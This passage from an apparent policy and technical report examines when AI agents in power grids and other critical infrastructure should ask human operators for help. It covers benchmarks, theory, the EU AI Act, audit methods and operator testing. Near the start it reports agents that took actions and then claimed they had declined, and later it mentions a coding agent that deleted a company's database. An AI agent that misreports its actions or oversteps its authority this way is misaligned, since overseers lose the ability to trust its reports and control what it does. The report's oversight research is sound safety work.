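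A system could prevent some of these failures by enforcing the order of steps, for example by rejecting the cancellation until the agent has found another seat. On the grid, it could keep a line connected until the agent has confirmed that the neighbouring lines can carry the load.

The agents' reports could also mislead. In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have stopped, it took the action and then reported that it had declined. In another 17.8%, it held back without clearly refusing or asking, so an operator might not realise she had a decision to make. She would need a log of the agent's commands as well as its messages.

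### When Claude Code stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines ordinary use instead of specially built tests. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The body of the study and The Decoder both make this comparison, but Kostov's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reproduces a version that compares Claude's questions with users' interruptions on complex tasks.

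| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user choose between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it missing context | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
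| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

*The most common reasons, from Anthropic.*

Some of the interruptions to supply context were probably missed escalations that the user caught in time. The study can't show how many others went unnoticed. Trinh and colleagues could count missed questions because they had planted the gaps, but in ordinary use nobody has a list of what the agent should have asked. Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. Anthropic also relied on Claude to classify the sessions.

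Users changed how they supervised the agent as they gained experience. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening. That can work for code, which a programmer can test before release, but an operator can't interrupt a switching command that takes effect in a fraction of a second.

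Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built on its models, and judged only 0.8% irreversible. If a grid agent took 1,000 actions a day with the same share, only eight would be irreversible and need a person's approval. A grid agent's share could be quite different, but a company could measure it before deciding that human approval takes too much time.

### Deciding whether to keep working

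The rule that Shaikh used to count the value of further evidence comes from optimal stopping, the mathematics of when to end a process. Let b be the agent's estimated chance of success after step t, and V(b, t) the lowest expected cost from there on. Then:

V(b, t) = min{ c + (1 - q) × L, k + E[V(b′, t + 1)] }

At each step, the model can either hand over, at a cost of c, to a stronger model that is right with probability q, or take one more step, at a cost of k, and decide again with an updated estimate b′ of its own chance of being right. At the last step, the alternative to handing over is finishing alone, which has an expected cost of (1 - b) × L, where L is the cost of an error. A program works backwards from the last step to find the best choice at each earlier one.

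Suppose L is 1, c is 0.15, q is 90%, k is 0.002 and the agent has a 60% chance of success. The expected loss is 0.40 if it finishes alone and 0.25 if it hands over, so handing over is the better of those two options. Now suppose the agent could first take one more step, which would produce a good sign in 90% of tasks that will succeed and in 10% of those that will fail. Its chance of success would be 93% after a good sign, so it should then finish alone, and 14% after a bad sign, so it should then hand over. Taking the step before deciding lowers the expected loss to about 0.147.

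Shaikh also tested early handovers on 257 short programming problems, using a fixed threshold instead of the full calculation. The small model alone solved 62.3% of the problems, and the larger one 80.9%. But the larger model solved only 54 (56%) of the 97 problems that the small one failed, so no handover rule could have raised the total above 83.3%. As with the grid operator, the larger model's average accuracy overstates how useful it is on difficult cases.

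The small model's early estimates of whether it would succeed were also barely better than chance. They ranked a success above a failure 51% of the time near the start and 76% at the end. The small model handed 37% of the problems to the larger one, on average 29% of the way through, and together the two models solved 74.7% of all the problems. They generated about as much text as the small model working alone, though each word from the larger model takes more computing.

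An agent gains nothing by handing a task to a helper who would also fail. In *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) therefore estimate the chance that help would improve the result, and have the agent ask for help when that chance is high enough. The user limits how often the agent may miss useful help. With a limit of 5%, the agent may go without help in at most 5% of the cases where help would have improved the result.

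To keep to the limit, the method also requests help in a small random share of the cases that seem not to need it. If one of these checks shows that help mattered, the method lowers its threshold for asking. In tests on medical diagnosis, database questions, household planning and mathematics, it asked for help far less often than Gemini 2.5 Flash did on its own, and missed a similar or smaller share of useful help. But the limit applies to the long-run average and counts every miss equally, whether it blacks out a city or wastes ten minutes.

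### A guarantee against irreparable mistakes

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies agents that must avoid even a single catastrophe. Most learning algorithms try many actions and make up for their mistakes later, so a low average error rate is good enough for them, but it isn't when one mistake can't be undone. An agent that makes 1,000 decisions, each 99.9% safe, has only about a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

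They therefore multiply the chances of safety over all the decisions. Let m_t be the chance that the action of a human mentor would avoid catastrophe at step t, and a_t the chance for the agent's action. The agent's regret over T steps is:

R = (m₁ × m₂ × … × m_T) - (a₁ × a₂ × … × a_T)

The agent can't learn by trial and error, because an action it has never tried might be excellent or disastrous. Instead, it can ask the mentor what she would do. It also assumes local generalization, which means that an action the mentor would take in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. Formally, the difference in safety is at most a constant, L, times the distance between the two situations. The agent asks when a situation is unfamiliar and otherwise acts on what it has learned.

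Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that can ask a mentor for help either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfect. Their guarantee that an agent can avoid both outcomes also assumes that the mentor's way of deciding belongs to a known family of rules simple enough to learn. Under that assumption, the agent's regret (how much less safe it is than the mentor) and the share of steps at which it asks for help both approach zero as the number of steps grows.

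*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also do useful work in a world that never resets. Regret here is the total reward the agent loses compared with the mentor. If n numbers describe each situation, the upper limit on regret grows as T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)). Halving the limit on average regret per step therefore takes 2^(2n + 2) times as many steps, which is 16 times as many when n is 1 and about four million times as many when n is 10. The 2023 competition grid had 186 lines, so n could be much larger there. An agent may learn much faster than this worst case, but the result doesn't guarantee that it will.

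A live grid may not meet the theory's other assumptions either. One is that the mentor answers every question before the agent has to act, but nobody could have done so in the last 90 seconds of the Iberian blackout. Another is that the mentor follows a fixed policy, but operators tire, change shifts and lose practice. Even if the assumptions hold, the guarantee only compares the agent's performance with its mentor's, so an agent that learns from operators who would have failed to prevent a blackout may fail too.

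Local generalization is also doubtful near a limit. A line may need no action at 99% of its rating but immediate action at 101%. A large enough L allows such jumps, but the assumption then guarantees little except in nearly identical situations. Perhaps the biggest difficulty is that the agent has to recognize an unfamiliar situation from its inputs. When two blocked speed probes on an Airbus agreed with each other, the readings looked normal, and an agent with similarly misleading sensors would have no reason to ask for help.

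### From office tasks to control rooms

Escalation behaviour differs between models in ways that their size and general ability do not predict. This is the result most likely to carry over to infrastructure, so a company has to measure escalation in the model it plans to use. The benchmark scores probably carry over poorly, because the tests leave out much of what makes escalation difficult in a control room. HiL-Bench's simulated human answers immediately and does not tire, and neither HiL-Bench nor AgentAbstain penalises an agent for harm done while it waits.

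The tests also contain far more cases that need a human than real operations do. Every HiL-Bench task has gaps, and half the AgentAbstain tasks call for stopping. Suppose an agent asks in 80% of the cases where it should and in 5% of those where it shouldn't. If half of all cases need a human, 94% of its questions are useful, but if only one in 1,000 needs a human, fewer than 2% are. An agent that appears to have good judgement in a benchmark could therefore send operators almost nothing but needless questions.

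The tests are also too small for the grid's threshold. To show with 95% confidence that an agent is wrong in fewer than one in 400 of the decisions it makes alone, a company would need about 1,200 such decisions in a row without a mistake, but AgentAbstain has only 526 tasks in total.

A grid company could build a more relevant test in its own simulator. It could run each storm twice, once with correct data and once with an outdated line status like the one that caused errors in MISO's estimator in 2003. As in HiL-Bench, the agent should find the error only if it checks the flows. The simulated operator should take several minutes to reply and sometimes be wrong, and the line should keep heating while the agent waits. The company could then score each run by its cost in dollars, including the operator's time, and repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

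## Legal duties and audits of escalation

The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of some AI systems in critical infrastructure from December 2027, but it doesn't limit how often an agent may fail to ask for help. A company that wants to know whether its agent asks at the right times has to design its own audit and test its operators as well as the agent.

### Which systems the AI Act covers

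The Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. In infrastructure, these are safety components used to run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a system can qualify if its maker intends it to prevent harm to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them.

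According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 interpret this category narrowly. A system falls within it only if it directly protects the physical infrastructure and its user is a company that the authorities have designated as a "critical entity".

| AI system | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Detects anomalies in grid stability or load distribution | Yes |
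| Monitors traffic and adjusts traffic lights | Yes |
| Forecasts electricity demand, with separate safety functions | No |
| Watches a grid's computers for cyberattacks | No |
| Manages trouble tickets for critical digital infrastructure | No |

*Examples from the draft guidelines, as McCann FitzGerald summarises them. The European Commission describes its examples as not exhaustive.*

An agent that relieves overloaded lines would probably count as high-risk, but its supplier might prefer to call it an optimiser. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, explains that a system intended solely for optimisation or automation has no safety function, and that the supplier determines the intended purpose. Calling the agent an optimiser should not be enough to avoid the Act, because a system can still qualify as high-risk based on the consequences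 of its failure.

Security agents are harder to classify. An agent that mistakenly disconnects a waterworks' pump controller could interrupt the water supply, but the draft guidelines exclude systems used only for cybersecurity. Coding agents like the one that deleted PocketOS's database would almost certainly fall outside the infrastructure category.

### What suppliers and users must do

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's current text, requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, and override or reverse its output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

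The Act also requires a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. Cutting a grid agent's access is not enough, because if someone stops the agent after it has raised output at one power station but before it has lowered output at another, the grid has too much power. The supplier has to decide which half-finished actions the system should complete and which it should reverse.

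*Article 26*, also published by the European Commission, covers companies that use these systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to think a system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities. They must also report serious incidents immediately and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

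These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the infrastructure systems described here. A system already in use by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, but suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption also covers new copies of an existing model, so a supplier can keep selling an unchanged design after the deadline.

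Replacing the language model can alter when an agent asks for help, even if the rest of the product stays the same. Suppliers and regulators may well disagree about whether such an update is a significant change.

### What the Act leaves open

Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context, but sets no escalation threshold, maximum response time or staffing level. It is more specific about remote biometric identification, where at least two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act has no similar rule for cutting power to a city, and no equivalent of the hourly limits in alarm standards or the kill switch in the EU's trading rules.

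Lawmakers have good reasons not to set a single numerical threshold, since a suitable one depends on how much harm errors and delay would cause. Technical standards could provide the detail that the law leaves out, but they are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and are still developing the others.

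Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) note in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation, and they suggest matching oversight to the task. Software could stabilise the grid within milliseconds by itself and run steady operations under a supervisor who can interrupt it. A person would approve each high-consequence step in restoring service, and in a crisis people would set the software's goals and limits. This division is sensible, but a company still has to decide when a routine disturbance has become a crisis, and its operators may not recognise the change until later.

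### Rules and advice in North America

In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and other agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The voluntary guidance advises companies to keep people involved in critical decisions, test AI systems continuously and plan for their failure.

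The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes standards that US grid companies must follow once the federal energy regulator approves them. One of these, TOP-010-1, requires a monitor for failed alarms. Another, EOP-008, requires companies to test their backup for a lost control centre every year. The test must include at least two continuous hours of running on the backup. Neither standard was written for AI agents or covers when an agent should ask a human operator, but the annual test is a useful model for checking whether staff can work without an agent.

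*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), an agenda from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, predicts that AI will leave people fewer chances to intervene in real time or reverse course. It calls for companies and governments to adopt remedies now, before changes become too expensive. The agenda is not binding, but the EU's exemption for existing systems supports its case for acting early. Under that exemption, an agent installed in 2027 could still be running in 2035 without ever having had to meet the oversight duties.

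### Logs and shadow trials

An audit starts with a log of every decision, including those the agent made alone. Each entry should contain the agent's plan, its stated confidence, the threshold in force, whether it acted or asked, and the outcome. If the agent asked, the entry should also record what it would have done on its own, so that auditors can count needless escalations.

Six months of logs will often be too little for an audit. The winner of the 2021 grid competition would have logged only about 610 actions in that time, too few to check an error rate of one in 400. A company that deletes its logs after six months may also have no record of a winter storm when it audits the agent in autumn.

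Audits of escalation should also cover automatic monitors. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends software that watches an agent and either stops it or calls a person when something looks wrong. Monitoring should be stronger, the report says, when stakes are high, actions are irreversible or the agent has many tools to choose from. It also warns that a poorly calibrated monitor may overwhelm operators or miss critical failures. An auditor should therefore count the monitor's alerts together with the agent's questions.

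Before the agent controls anything, the company can run it in shadow mode, where it receives live data and records what it would do while the operators run the grid as usual. When the agent and an operator disagree, an experienced engineer judges both plans without knowing which is whose. She should also check some cases where they agreed, since both may be wrong.

A shadow trial can't show how the agent handles the results of its own actions, since the grid responds only to the operators. It also can't show how the operators will behave once they rely on the agent. Simulations and a gradual rollout are needed to test both.

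### Three hundred planted cases

Ordinary operation may produce only a few cases a year that need a human, so an auditor has to create more. In a simulator, she might feed the agent a false line status, or give it a problem that it can fix only by exceeding its authority. She also needs to include ordinary cases in which the agent should act without asking, or an agent that asks about everything would pass.

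Suppose the agent misses a share m of the cases that need a human. If the cases are independent, the chance that it misses none of n is (1 - m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of m at which this chance falls to 5%:

m = 1 - 0.05^(1/n)

If an audit of 300 cases finds no misses, the 95% upper confidence bound on the agent's miss rate for such cases is 0.99%. An agent with a higher miss rate would have less than a 5% chance of getting all 300 right.

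| Planted cases | Upper bound with no misses | Upper bound with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1,200 | 0.25% | 0.40% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

The cases have to be independent. An auditor might generate 300 tests by making 30 small variations on each of ten storms. If the agent either passes all the variations on a storm or fails them all, the auditor has only ten independent cases, and the upper bound is 26%.

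The bound also applies only to cases like those planted. An agent that detects 300 false line readings may still miss a different kind of fault. The auditor can reduce this risk by taking cases from past accidents and asking engineers outside the project to invent others. She still can't estimate how often the agent would miss kinds of failure that nobody imagined.

### Error against coverage

The auditor can use the shadow trial to see what each possible threshold would have done. She sorts the decisions by the agent's confidence, then calculates the coverage and error rate for each threshold. Here is an invented trial of 1,000 decisions, in which the agent's plan was wrong 40 times:

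| Threshold | Coverage | Wrong actions | Error rate when acting alone | Error rate among the decisions added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50% | 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 97% | 70% | 4 | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 16 | 1.8% | 6% |
| None | 100% | 40 | 4% | 24% |

The last column matters most for choosing a threshold. Lowering the threshold from 97% to 90% adds 200 decisions that are wrong 6% of the time, even though the overall error rate rises only to 1.8%. If an operator would be wrong on 5% of them and could answer immediately at almost no cost, the agent should send them to her. If waiting for her costs $8,000, as with the overloaded line, the agent should make those decisions itself. It should hand over the final 100 decisions in either case.

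The agent's calibration needs a separate check in rare conditions. Suppose the agent states 95% confidence in 10,000 decisions. It is right in 96% of the 9,800 made in ordinary weather and in 60% of the 200 made during storms. Its overall accuracy is 95.3%, so it looks well calibrated even though it is badly overconfident during storms. The 60% figure has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. With only 20 storm decisions, the margin would be about 21 points, so the company would probably have to add simulated storms.

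### A threshold with a guarantee

Conformal risk control, a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues published in 2022, turns such a trial into a threshold with a mathematical guarantee. Let λ be the threshold, n the number of recorded decisions, and e(λ) the number in which the agent would have acted and been wrong. Raising λ can only turn actions into questions, so e(λ) never increases as λ rises. To limit wrong actions to a share α of all decisions, the company picks the lowest threshold for which:

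(e(λ) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next decision goes wrong. If the next decision is drawn the same way as the recorded ones, the chance that the agent acts on it and is wrong is at most α.

In the invented trial, a limit of 1% allows up to nine wrong actions, because 10/1,001 is just under 1%. The 97% threshold passes with four wrong actions and the 90% threshold fails with 16, so the lowest suitable threshold lies between them. The method does not assume that the agent's confidence is accurate. An agent with useless confidence scores would end up with a very high threshold and ask about nearly everything.

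The guarantee holds only on average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, so a company that happened to record unusually easy decisions may choose too low a threshold. Even this guarantee needs at least 399 recorded decisions, all without a wrong action, for a limit of one in 400.

It also fails when conditions shift. Suppose storms account for 2% of decisions, and the agent acts wrongly in 30% of storm decisions and 0.4% of others. Its overall error rate is 0.99%, within the limit. In a month when storms account for 20% of decisions, the same agent with the same threshold acts wrongly in 6.3% of its decisions. A new power line, a model update or an attacker who has studied the agent can have a similar effect.

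A separate threshold for storms would help if the company has enough storm cases to set one. The agent could also ask about everything once conditions look unfamiliar, but it would then send the most questions when its operators are busiest.

### Testing the people who answer

An auditor should measure response time from when the agent asks a question to when it receives a usable answer. The share of answers that arrive in time is more useful than the average response time, which can hide missed deadlines. If operators answer nine questions in two minutes each and the tenth in 30 minutes, the average is 4.8 minutes, but a tenth of the answers miss a five-minute deadline. The auditor should calculate this share separately for night shifts and for periods when several questions arrive together.

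To find out how often operators notice a bad plan, the company can plant errors in some of the plans it sends them. The software has to intercept any approval of these plans so that nothing reaches the grid. Operators should know that such tests take place but not when, and each test should count towards the agent's attention budget because it takes up operators' time.

These figures can reveal that the agent is not the weakest part of the system. Suppose it asks about 99% of its bad plans, operators answer 90% of questions in time, and they catch 75% of the errors they review. If a late answer is useless, people stop only 67% of the bad plans:

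0.99 × 0.90 × 0.75 ≈ 0.67

Raising the operators' catch rate from 75% to 90% adds 13 percentage points, while improving the agent until it asks about 99.9% of its bad plans adds less than one. A company that spends its whole audit budget on the agent could miss this. The company also needs to plant enough errors to measure the catch rate precisely. If operators catch 45 of 60, the true rate could plausibly be between 62% and 85%.

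The company should repeat the audit after each change to the model, its instructions or its tools, and keep some planted cases secret from the supplier. But repeating the audit makes it more likely that a flawed version will pass by luck. An agent that misses 1% of cases has about a 5% chance of handling 300 without a miss. If the supplier submits ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The auditor should therefore record every attempt and test the chosen version again on new cases.

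### Running the plant without the AI

A company may also become unable to operate without its agent. In *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, a commentary for the research organisation RAND, Price (2026) warns that training and career pipelines could collapse if employers assume that permanent automation is imminent, which might leave too few people for essential work. A rule letting operators take over is of little use if the company has stopped training people to do so.

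One proposal would require a company to prove that its plant can run for 72 hours without AI. A test that long involves every shift, so it exposes staffing gaps that an hour's drill with the best crew could miss. The company switches off the agent and any displays that depend on it, then measures how long the crew takes to reach stable manual control, perhaps against a target of 30 minutes. It also records the crew's mistakes and the share of staff who have ever done the exercise.

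Most escalation drills should happen in a simulator, because a live drill could cause the failure it is meant to prepare for. Short live tests on quiet days can check what a simulator may leave out, such as whether the phone numbers still work. Some drills should be unannounced, as in the tests of airline pilots. Even if 12 crews each pass one drill, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%.

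A drill may also show that manual operation is possible only at lower output. If the agent runs lines closer to their limits than people can manage, the operators will need to reduce the load before they take over. The company should find out in advance how much they need to reduce it and how fast. When the company switches the agent back on, it can start by having the agent only make recommendations, and compare them with the operators' decisions before letting the agent act again.

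### Who takes the blame

Oversight duties can turn the operator into a scapegoat. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone" because the person nearest the machine absorbs the blame for its failure, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. If an operator approves hundreds of sound plans and then a bad one, her name will be on the bad approval even if she had only 20 seconds to read the plan. Ben Green, in a 2022 critique of oversight rules for government algorithms, argues that people often can't do the checking such rules assign to them, so the rules may make a flawed system look safe.

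Supporters of the AI Act can reply that its duties fall on the supplier and the company. The company has to choose competent overseers and give them authority and support, and an overseer with only 20 seconds to read a complicated plan has little support. Courts can also look beyond the person at the controls, as the Paris appeal court did when it convicted Airbus and Air France over flight 447.

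That reply is convincing only if someone can show what conditions the operator faced. Green proposes requiring institutions to provide evidence that human oversight works before they rely on it, and the tests with planted errors would supply some of that evidence. If trained operators miss a quarter of planted errors, one missed error is weak evidence that a particular operator was careless. If most of them can't judge a certain kind of plan in the time available, the company should give them more time, forbid the action, or take responsibility for letting the agent decide.
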